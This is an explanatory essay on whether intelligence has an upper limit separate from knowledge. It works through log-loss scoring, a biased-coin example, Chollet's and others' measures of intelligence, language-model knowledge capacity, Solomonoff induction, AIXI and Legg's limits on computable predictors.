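# Does intelligence have an upper limit apart from knowledge?

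## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence has a limit?

Whether intelligence has an upper limit is a question in the theory of learning and prediction. In the narrow sense used here, intelligence is how well a system, human or machine, finds patterns in a given body of knowledge and uses them to predict what it has not yet seen. Knowledge includes everything that others have told the system, everything it has observed, and every assumption that its makers or its evolution built into it. If intelligence is separated from knowledge in this way, there could be a best method of using a given body of knowledge, one that no other method could beat with the same knowledge. A system that used this method could still predict better by gathering more evidence, and a system that only approximated it could improve by computing for longer.

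An upper bound on intelligence is a level that no system can exceed, even if no system ever reaches it. Such a natural limit differs from a cap that people choose to impose. The journalist Casey Newton reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) that speakers at a Berkeley conference floated imposed limits on AI in October 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits that November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

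Some definitions of intelligence include more than prediction. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which also takes planning and action. Prediction is the part that can be scored most exactly with mathematics, and it is closely tied to learning. Peter Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, equates learning with finding regularity, and counts data as regular if they can be described more briefly. The more an observer can shorten a record, the more pattern the observer has found in it. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it. The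 third is random except that it has about four times as many 0s as 1s, which allows it to be shortened by a fixed proportion.

Some evidence suggests that compression matters beyond strings of digits. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites measurements of language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text, in which models that compress text better also do better on other tasks, and the relationship is nearly linear. This correlation makes compression a useful measure of ability, but it doesn't show that ability consists only of compression.

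### Scoring predictions in bits

The usual penalty for a prediction is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.15 bits if that probability was 90%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 3.32 bits if it was 10%. A forecaster who was certain of the outcome gets no penalty, and one who declared it impossible gets an infinite penalty.

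The sum of the penalties over a sequence equals the number of bits needed to write the sequence in a code built from those predictions. Conversely, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that any file compressor, such as gzip, can be used as a predictor. A continuation is more probable if it makes the compressed file shorter.

Now suppose that each outcome has a definite probability. Only a forecaster who states exactly those probabilities achieves the lowest possible average loss, which is called the entropy. Forecasting skill therefore has an upper limit, because no forecaster can have a lower average loss than this. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) applies this to text. The expected length of the compressed file is within two bits of the model's expected total log loss, and that loss is lowest, and equal to the entropy,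 when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

This limit holds only on average. A forecaster who put all their probability on one exact sequence, and happened to be right, would get a perfect score of zero. Grünwald shows by counting that such luck is rare. Because there are few short descriptions, any code chosen before a fair coin is tossed has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits on the results.

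### A coin that lands heads 90 times in 100

Three forecasters watch the same 100 tosses, 90 of them heads, and state a probability of heads before each one.

The stubborn forecaster always says 50%. Every toss costs her 1 bit whatever happens, so she ends on 100 bits.

The learner starts from a prior, the probabilities or assumptions that one holds before any data arrive. His prior is uniform, meaning that he treats every possible bias of the coin, from never heads to always heads, as equally likely. Updating this prior gives a simple rule, which Pierre-Simon Laplace advocated. The learner adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record so far, and takes the resulting frequency of heads as his probability of heads on the next toss. That probability is 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after a single head, and 10/12 after nine heads and a tail. His total does not depend on the order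 of the tosses. It is log₂ 101 plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to place 10 tails among 100 tosses, which is 6.7 plus 44.0, or about 50.6 bits.

The informed forecaster knows before the first toss that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, so she gives heads a 90% probability on every toss. Her loss is 0.152 bits on each of the 90 heads and 3.32 bits on each of the 10 tails. The total is 13.7 plus 33.2, or about 46.9 bits.

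The differences between these totals divide the stubborn forecaster's 100 bits into parts:

| Part | Bits | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 49.4 | Noticing from the tosses that heads is common |
| Missing knowledge | 3.7 | Knowing the bias before the first toss |
| Noise | 46.9 | Nothing, for someone who sees only the outcomes |

The 3.7 bits come from the learner's lack of knowledge, not a lack of intelligence. If the coin came from a bag in which every bias was equally common, no method would have a lower average loss than his. He has made the best possible use of what he knows, and could do better only by knowing more. Intelligence might have a limit apart from knowledge in this sense. The learner has reached that limit, and the informed forecaster still has a lower loss.

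Evidence gradually replaces the missing knowledge. In a formula from Grünwald, the number of extra bits due to not knowing the bias is half the logarithm of the number of tosses, plus a constant that depends on the bias and the prior. For this coin, that gives the 3.7 bits at 100 tosses. At 10,000 tosses with the same share of heads, it gives about 7.1 bits, while the noise has grown to about 4,690 bits. Not knowing the bias then adds less than a thousandth of a bit per toss.

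The learner needs some prior. If he stated only the frequency of heads so far, with no imaginary tosses, he would say 100% after an opening run of heads, and he would receive an infinite penalty at the first tail. Every learner brings some assumption to the data, so comparing two systems "with the same knowledge" requires a formal definition of what each one started with.

Noise also depends on what the forecaster can see. Someone who filmed each launch with a fast enough camera might predict individual tosses correctly and finish well under 46.9 bits. That person would have more knowledge than the informed forecaster, but wouldn't need to be any better at using it.

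### Existence, nearness and diminishing returns

People who argue about a ceiling on intelligence often conflate the claims that a limit exists, that humans or machines are near it, and that getting closer to it brings little benefit. Any of these claims can be false while another is true.

Games show that a limit can exist without being reachable in practice. Hutter points out that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an optimal strategy would exist and simple programs could learn it, so the limit would be within reach. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. That search is far too long to carry out, so players can keep getting closer to perfect chess without reaching it. Hutter's own measure of general intelligence also has a maximum, which belongs to an uncomputable ideal agent called AIXI. He doubts that humans are close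 to this maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose classification Hutter adopts, likewise lists limits on possible intelligence and diminishing returns as two separate obstacles to runaway progress. The coin example shows that a learner can be close to the limit and still have much to gain, depending on what the predictions are for. The informed forecaster's log loss is 53.1 bits lower than the stubborn forecaster's, and the learner has closed 93% of that gap, leaving 3.7 bits. But if the learner and the informed forecaster bet on the tosses at even odds, each splitting their whole fortune between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they state, each bit of log loss avoided doubles a bettor's final fortune. The informed forecaster therefore ends with about thirteen times as much money as the learner.

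Unlike with the coin, nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so nobody can calculate how much of it is noise. In his November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the average log loss per token (a word or a piece of one) of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. Pachocki does not expect any model to reach zero, since that would mean predicting every token with certainty, but he writes that the entropy of the data, which is the lowest average loss any model could achieve, is unknown. He also expects that as models approach that limit, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

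That last expectation rests on the observation that new abilities, most recently in mathematics and cybersecurity, appeared as the loss fell. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), replies that everything about these models improves over time, so loss and abilities would improve together even if one did not drive the other. He adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in between through later stages of training and through reasoning in written steps before they answer. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning does not change the score. A model's log loss on text therefore captures only part of what it can do with its knowledge, and a lower limit on that loss would not by itself set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

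### Which ceiling comes first

Even if a best possible predictor exists, other limits may stop a real system long before it predicts that well. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) asks where the intelligence of AI systems that help build their own successors might level off. He uses "intelligence" more loosely, to mean cognitive capability in general, and lists six kinds of ceiling.

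The highest limits are those of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game in which its opponent starts with the advantage, and it might be unable to predict outcomes that depend on chaos or the choices of other agents. The next limits are on intelligence per unit of resource. Even perfect algorithms on perfect hardware need matter and energy, and the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. A mind that drew on the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star, but it would take a very long time to arrive.

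Two more ceilings come from how people currently build these systems. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may get much less out of a given amount of computation than some other design would. The stubborn forecaster is an extreme case of a ceiling in the algorithm. A million more tosses would not help her, because her method ignores them.

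Training data set another limit. Ord notes that the available data lack a lot of information in many domains, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words or that depends on context. Even a very intelligent system could then be unable to acquire certain skills because it has nothing to learn them from. Finally, progress may stall before it reaches any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

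Only the ceiling at the top of this list is a limit on intelligence apart from knowledge. The others concern resources, engineering, data or a bad starting point, and a system meets whichever of them is lowest at the time. Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume that the process would stop only at the very top, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He thinks it might level off significantly lower, and that different starting points might lead to different levels. It is harder to say how far apart the ceilings are because, as he also stresses, there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence. If AI progress flattened, an observer could not tell from the plateau alone which ceiling the systems had met, or how much improvement was possible beyond it.

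## Can intelligence be measured apart from knowledge?

Psychologists have long distinguished the ability to learn from what a person has learned. Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory separates fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the skills and knowledge a person has built up. A puzzle made of abstract shapes mostly tests fluid intelligence, and a vocabulary quiz mostly tests crystallised intelligence. In 1996 Phillip Ackerman similarly distinguished intelligence as process, meaning how efficiently someone reasons, from intelligence as knowledge, meaning what they know about particular subjects.

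A tester can often assume that people from similar backgrounds bring similar knowledge to an abstract puzzle. But a language model's training data may include thousands of such puzzles with their solutions. To compare the model with a person or another model, the tester has to measure their prior knowledge or make it equal.

### Skill in proportion to information

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) tries to measure a system's knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and argues that skill alone does not prove intelligence. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess. But a machine's developers can give it skill through built-in knowledge or practice. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on rules that its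 programmers wrote. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's extreme case is a table that stores the right action for each situation in its practice data. For a new situation, it returns the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalising at all.

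His formula therefore divides skill by the information that went into it. He measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The yardstick for a task is its solution, the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The formula combines four quantities:

- Skill is the average score that the system's finished program would get over all possible tests of the task.
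- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one already has the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples perfectly. It is zero if that simplest program also passes the test.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the solution.

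For each task, Chollet multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty and divides by priors plus experience. He then averages the results, giving more weight to tasks that people value more.

Suppose a solution is 1,000 bits long and three systems reach the same skill. The fast learner starts with 100 of the bits and learns the other 900 the first time it sees the training examples. The slow learner also starts with 100 bits but learns nothing until it sees the examples a third time, so its experience includes the 900 bits three times. The preloaded system starts with 800 bits and learns the other 200. The simplest program that fits the examples leaves 500 bits of the solution missing for the fast and slow learners, and 100 for the preloaded system.

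| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| Preloaded system | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The preloaded system gets the lowest score because its developers had left it little to work out, even though its priors and experience add up to the same total as the fast learner's.

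The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the informal idea but does not find the mathematics convincing. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most some constant, which theorists usually ignore, but Chollet's quantities are ratios, and a large constant can greatly change a ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task has a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 in one language, which is nearly the easiest possible. In another language, where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is nearly the hardest possible.

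Gurevich accepts in principle that researchers could agree on one language with as little built into it as possible. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. He concludes that the mathematics can inspire Chollet but shouldn't be taken literally. His argument also shows how the choice of language can build knowledge into the measurement. If a language has a short command that prints one particular random string of a million digits, that string counts as simple because the designer built it into the language.

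Chollet says that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical. He recommends comparing systems that have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, and counting how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. His ARC puzzles follow this approach and assume only basic notions of objects, goals, number and geometry that people seem to be born with.

### Equal knowledge and equal computation

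The intelligence of two systems can be compared without measuring how much they know, as long as both know the same things. Hendrik Luuk (2026) bases his definition of intelligence on this in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In his definition, the systems get the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses for a series of problems in some field. An agreed testing procedure, such as a laboratory experiment, determines whether each hypothesis is accepted. Accepted hypotheses count for at least as much near the top of the list as lower down, and the system with the higher average score is more intelligent in that field.

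Suppose the three places on a list of hypotheses are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A system whose first and third hypotheses pass gets 4 of the 6 points, or 0.67. A system whose second and third hypotheses pass gets 3 points, or 0.50. Both found two correct hypotheses, but the first system was better at predicting which was most likely to pass.

Accessible knowledge includes everything relevant that a system can read with the permissions it has at the start. It excludes the results of new experiments and anything the system could get only by hacking. With this definition, Luuk can separate the gains a system makes by knowing more from those it makes by using the same knowledge better.

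The definition also implies an upper bound, since no system can score above 1. Luuk notes that a system with incomplete knowledge must fall short of perfect selection, because perfect selection would require foreseeing the results of tests that nobody has run. Each combination of field, body of knowledge and computing budget therefore has a best attainable score. The definition does not determine how high that score is, or whether the same method would achieve it in every field.

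Luuk considers Archimedes as capable a thinker as Gauss or Einstein. But Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light, and Luuk thinks no amount of reasoning could have led him to relativity without them. A comparison based on discoveries alone would rank Einstein far above Archimedes, mostly because Einstein lived later.

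### Memorising and knowing

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Kang-Sin Choi, 2026) distinguishes memorising from knowing by how large a system has to be. A system memorises if its description gets longer as the number of answers it can give increases. It knows a field if its description stays the same length while the number of answers grows without limit. "Knowing" here means having a general rule, which is almost the opposite of having stored facts.

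Choi's measure, intelligence density, is the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give, divided by the length of its description in bits. A table of all products of two single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. Extending the table to 10,000 entries takes at least 70,000 bits, and the density falls below 0.0002. Long multiplication needs the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits, or about 800 bits in total. It can multiply numbers of any length, so its density keeps rising as the numbers get longer, to about 0.8 at 100 digits and 8 at 1,000.

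The same reasoning rules out a conversational lookup table. A table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Choi therefore proposes a practical test in which an examiner sets a problem so large that the system cannot have stored its answer, then checks whether each step of the working follows from the previous one by a short, regular rule. Choi counts both human brains and large language models as systems that know.

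The measure detects that a system has a general rule, but Choi deliberately leaves out how the system acquired it. A child who worked out long multiplication alone would pass, and so would a program that an engineer wrote to do it. Chollet considers such a program a product of the engineer's intelligence, and itself no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Choi's density also has no maximum, because its value for any general rule rises with the size of the problems, but this doesn't show whether the ability to find rules has a limit.

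### How much knowledge a language model holds

Researchers can estimate how many bits of knowledge a language model stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts with a simple form, such as a country, the word "capital" and a city. They found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, even after rounding each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

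In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can beat chance only by storing what it has seen. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. When they trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less and began to generalise. Once a model is full, it can reduce its loss further only by finding regularities that cover many examples, much as long multiplication replaces an endless table of products.

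These figures depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels, and a straight-line fit across six model sizes gave only 0.78 bits per parameter. But in all three cases, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) relies on this to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they can recall. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

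If facts take up so much room, a model that looked them up when needed might reason just as well with far fewer parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". The online discussion *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing it as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. Developers are trying to build one with training methods that reward solving problems over recalling answers. If they succeed, it would show that most of a model's factual knowledge can be removed without reducing its intelligence.

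The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives two reasons why this might fail. A model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, so removing the examples would also remove the technique. Good reasoning may also depend on broad abstractions that do not fit into a small model. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a larger model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". It is unclear whether such an abstraction counts as knowledge or as part of the model's ability to think.

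### Concepts that make learning faster

That uncertainty is the main difficulty in separating intelligence from knowledge. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a mind's power depends more on its accumulated content than on its architecture, the basic design by which it learns. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that could improve itself would become superintelligent within weeks of passing a critical point. If Hanson is right, a better design would help much less than Yudkowsky expected, because the new system would still need an enormous stock of concepts and methods.

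Concepts, unlike isolated facts, make other things easier to learn. Consider a sequence of digits with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 everywhere else. For a mathematician, the primes are one of about a thousand familiar patterns, so she can specify them in 10 bits. A novice who has never heard of primes would have to spell out the definition, which might take 100 bits. Suppose both people halve a pattern's prior probability for each bit of its description and weigh the evidence perfectly. Each digit that the prime rule predicts correctly doubles its odds against the hypothesis that the digits are coin tosses. The mathematician will find the prime rule as likely as coin tosses after about 10 digits, and the novice after about 100.

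The mathematician needs a tenth of the data because somebody once taught her a concept. An examiner who saw only how fast each of them learned would conclude that she was far more intelligent. Chollet faces the same problem when he separates innate knowledge, which a fair test should control for, from innate learning strategies, which he regards as intelligence itself. He concedes in a footnote that this boundary is subjective because knowledge helps people acquire skills. The brain's navigation system, for example, could count as either knowledge or a learning strategy.

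Comparing systems with equal knowledge answers part of the objection. Once the novice learns what a prime number is, the two observers make the same predictions and correctly count as equally intelligent. Concepts can speed up learning without distorting the comparison, as long as both systems have the same ones. But the shared knowledge must then include concepts and methods, whereas Luuk formally defines knowledge as a set of propositions that experiments have confirmed. Algebraic notation, which he says Archimedes lacked, is not a proposition that an experiment could confirm.

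Two systems can also have access to the same knowledge without having learned it equally well. For example, one copy of a learning system might have trained on a library for months, while another copy can search that library but has never studied it. Under Luuk's definition, both have the same accessible knowledge, and his computing budget covers only the production of hypotheses, not earlier training. The trained copy would probably pass more tests and so count as more intelligent, even though both learn in the same way. Chollet would count what the trained copy had learned as priors or experience, and would not rate it as more intelligent for having learned it.

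A stricter comparison would give two untrained systems the same data and the same total computation, then compare their predictions on new data. Any concepts a system formed during training would be products of its intelligence. This is feasible for machines, but nobody can rerun a person's upbringing, let alone human evolution. Starting with untrained systems matters because the effects of small differences in learning ability accumulate. A student who forms useful concepts slightly faster than her classmate may know much more after ten years. Teaching the classmate all of that knowledge before testing them both would hide most of the effect of the student's ability.

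Luuk's own simulations, which he uses to support a bound on how much intelligence can speed up discovery, leave out this accumulation. He represents intelligence as a fixed probability of choosing the most productive hypothesis available. What an agent learns in the simulations gives it new hypotheses to test but never makes it better at choosing among them. Luuk acknowledges that the model omits the reuse of earlier results, which Hanson's argument depends on.

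Even a perfect comparison would not refute Hanson's claim about relative importance. Two systems with equal knowledge might differ measurably in intelligence, but differences in content could still explain most of what minds achieve, as Luuk's own account of Archimedes suggests.

A harder problem is whether to count a learner's prior as knowledge or as intelligence. Every learner needs a prior, as the coin example showed and as Chollet concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems. If a prior counts as knowledge, two learners with equal knowledge have the same prior and the same data. Given unlimited computation and no mistakes, they would make identical predictions, so they could differ in intelligence only by falling short of that ideal. If a prior counts as intelligence, a learner may succeed because its prior happens to suit the problem.

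The stubborn forecaster, who said 50% before every toss of the biased coin, could be a poor learner who ignored the evidence or a flawless one who began completely certain that the coin was fair. Her predictions would be the same in either case. Calling her unintelligent in the second case would require a reason to prefer some priors to others before any evidence arrives.

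## Is there a best possible predictor?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a reason to prefer some priors to others before any evidence arrives. A learner should keep every explanation that fits the observations, but trust short explanations more than long ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the first part of this advice to the Greek philosopher Epicurus and the second to the medieval friar William of Ockham. Solomonoff's method, now known as Solomonoff induction, is the leading candidate for a best possible predictor, although no computer can carry it out.

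### Weighing every explanation

Solomonoff treats an explanation as a computer program that reads the observations so far and gives a probability to each possible next one. The program for a fair coin always gives heads and tails 50% each. The program for a deck of cards in a known order gives the next card in that order a probability of 1. The learner starts with every such program. That covers a great deal, since Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, know of no evidence that a computer could not simulate the physical universe, at least well enough to give the right probabilities.

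The learner cannot weight all programs equally, because there are infinitely many and any fixed positive weight would add up to more than 100%. The weights must eventually shrink, so Solomonoff halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

Rathmanner and Hutter justify the halving by counting. Suppose a program of exactly 10 bits runs the world, and all 1,024 such programs are equally likely. If a program needs only 4 bits, the other 6 make no difference, so 64 of the 1,024 programs begin with it and behave identically. For a program that needs 7 bits, only 8 do. So the shorter program gets eight times the weight, a factor of two for each of the 3 bits it saves. In general, an explanation gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so the learner has to fix one idealised computer, called the reference machine,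 in advance.

After each observation, the learner multiplies each explanation's weight by the probability that explanation gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the explanations' forecasts. As a small example, suppose there are only three explanations, with invented lengths, and a series of coin tosses repeats the sequence heads, tails, tails (HTT) four times.

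| Explanation | Length | Weight before | Probability of the 12 tosses | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 86.5% | 1 in 4,096 | 0.8% |
| Heads a third of the time, at random | 6 bits | 10.8% | 1 in 2,076 | 0.2% |
| HTT repeats for ever | 8 bits | 2.7% | 1 | 99.0% |

The learner now gives heads a probability of about 99.5% on the next toss. Someone who tracked only the frequency of heads would settle on one third and lose about 0.92 bits per toss for as long as the pattern lasted.

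Different explanations can fit the same observations equally well. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people would continue with 10, using the rule "add 2". The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Both rules fit perfectly, so updating leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, and 10 is more probable only because of the prior. If the formula takes 30 bits more to write down than "add 2", it starts with about a billionth of that rule's weight.

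### The price of not being told the truth

Suppose that the process that really generates the observations is somewhere on the learner's list. The probability that the learner gives to any run of observations is a sum with one term for each explanation. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true process alone:

learner's probability ≥ 2⁻ᴷ × true probability

In terms of log loss, this becomes:

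learner's total log loss ≤ total log loss of someone who knows the truth + K

This holds for any number of observations, and K does not grow as the data accumulate. If the true process has a 1,000-bit program, the learner's excess loss over a million observations averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation.

In the example above, someone who knew the HTT rule would lose nothing. The learner loses 5.2 bits over the 12 tosses, which is within the 8-bit limit set by the rule's length. Even if the pattern never ends, all the later tosses together will add less than 0.02 bits to this loss.

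K is also the length of the shortest message that could have described the process to the learner. Not knowing the process therefore adds no more bits to the learner's loss than that message would have contained. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) also compares Solomonoff's predictor with an "informed" one that knows the true probabilities, like the informed forecaster in the coin example.

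For a sequence with no randomness in it, the bound limits the number of mistakes. If the learner always guesses the digit to which it gives the higher probability, a wrong guess means that it gave the true digit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to its total loss. The learner can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes on a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, even if the sequence never ends. Random processes will always produce surprises, but Rathmanner and Hutter show that the learner's probabilities approach the true ones. The squared distance between the two sets of probabilities at each step, summed over all time, has an expected value of at most 0.69 times K. Because this sum is finite, the distances must shrink towards zero.

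The learner can also become confident in exact laws, which a uniform prior does not allow. Suppose there are a million ravens and someone has seen 1,000, all black. By Laplace's rule, the probability that every raven is black is still only about 0.1%, because a uniform prior gives no exact proportion any weight of its own. Under Solomonoff's prior, "all ravens are black" has a short program and a positive weight, so belief in it rises towards certainty as more black ravens are seen.

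The inequality also compares the learner with forecasting methods that do not use the true probabilities. Every computable forecasting method is a program on the list, so none can beat the learner by more bits than its program contains. For a trained language model, that program includes all its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each could be up to 8 trillion bits ahead of a learner that starts with no data.

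Most of that lead would be knowledge. If the learner had first read the model's training data, it could reconstruct the model from the training code and settings. Its possible disadvantage would fall from trillions of bits to roughly the length of that code, perhaps a few million bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* formalizes this idea for the true process. The learner's future loss depends on how complex the process is given the past observations, with a correction for the chance that those observations were misleading.

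A best possible predictor therefore exists in a qualified sense. If the process generating the data were drawn at random with probabilities equal to the learner's weights, no method would have a lower expected loss. For any computable process, a better method of learning from the same data could reduce the total expected loss by at most a fixed number of bits, so the average reduction per prediction would shrink towards zero as the data grew.

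### From predicting to acting

Legg and Hutter extend the theory to agents, meaning systems that choose actions. An agent acts in an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. An environment can be anything from a coin-guessing game to chess, provided that a program could run it and that the total reward never exceeds 1. Their measure of intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

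Here π is the agent, μ stands for each computable environment in turn, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum is an average of the agent's performance across all these environments, weighted toward the simple ones, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Deep Blue would get a low score. It excels at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to write down, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. A crude agent that recorded which action had brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it could exploit regularities in many simple environments.

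The measure rewards choices that are good on average, not lucky ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. Any intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by the thirteenth note, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says it then. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. The intelligent player made the best use of what he knew, and only more knowledge could have saved him.

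Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has the highest possible score, almost by definition, because it maximises the same weighted average that the measure uses. It weights all computable environments the way Solomonoff's learner weights explanations, and updates the weights using everything that has happened so far. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some computable environments give no reward no matter what the agent does.

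Perfect play is achievable in tic-tac-toe but out of practical reach in chess. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He also thinks people could easily design a game that no computer in the accessible universe could play perfectly. He argues that systems that do reach the best possible performance can differ only in their speed and in the information available to them.

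### A bound that no computer can reach

Calculating the weights exactly would require knowing what every program eventually outputs. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approximate the probability of the data by running more programs for longer, adding a program's weight to a total whenever its output matches the data. The total rises towards the correct probability, but nobody can tell how large the remaining error is.

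AIXI's score is an upper bound even though it is out of reach, and computable agents can come as close to it as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less. In that version, an agent's early actions determine nearly all of its score. A computer could easily follow a table listing AIXI's early actions for every possible history, and it would score almost as high as AIXI, but the proof gives no way to fill in the table.

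One practical substitute considers a program's running time as well as its length. Leonid Levin's universal search, which *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes as an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction, runs all programs side by side and gives each program half as much time as one that is a bit shorter in length, counting in binary digits. It is still very slow, since finding a 50-bit explanation takes about a quadrillion times as long as running it.

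José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test applies Levin's idea to psychological testing. People continue letter sequences, each rated by a complexity measure that includes running time. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) is rated 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) is rated 12. Legg and Hutter consider the results from human subjects reasonable, but they object that the test covers only prediction, not action.

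### Why powerful predictors must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) investigates whether a short, elegant program could do nearly as well as Solomonoff's learner. The conditions are generous, since predictors have unlimited time, memory and data, and a predictor counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For any computable predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that it always predicts wrongly. At each step, a program computes the predictor's next guess and prints the other digit. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex too. Adding randomness to the predictor does not help, because the program can print whichever digit the predictor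 gives the lower probability. The construction fails for Solomonoff's learner only because no program can compute its predictions.

So there is no best computable predictor. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence that it gets completely wrong and another program predicts correctly. The limit on prediction is higher than any computable predictor can reach.

Legg also constructs a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits. It runs all programs of up to that length and waits until the ones that print for ever have produced enough output to compare with the data. To determine when to stop waiting, it must be given the number of programs that print for ever. That number takes about n bits to write down, and those bits account for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. Legg describes the extra complexity of such predictors as special information that nobody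 could learn from watching the sequence. The most powerful computable predictors are therefore complex mainly because of the knowledge built into them.

He adds that in any consistent formal system, nobody can prove that a predictor has this power if its complexity is above some limit, probably around 1,000 bits, even when it does have it.

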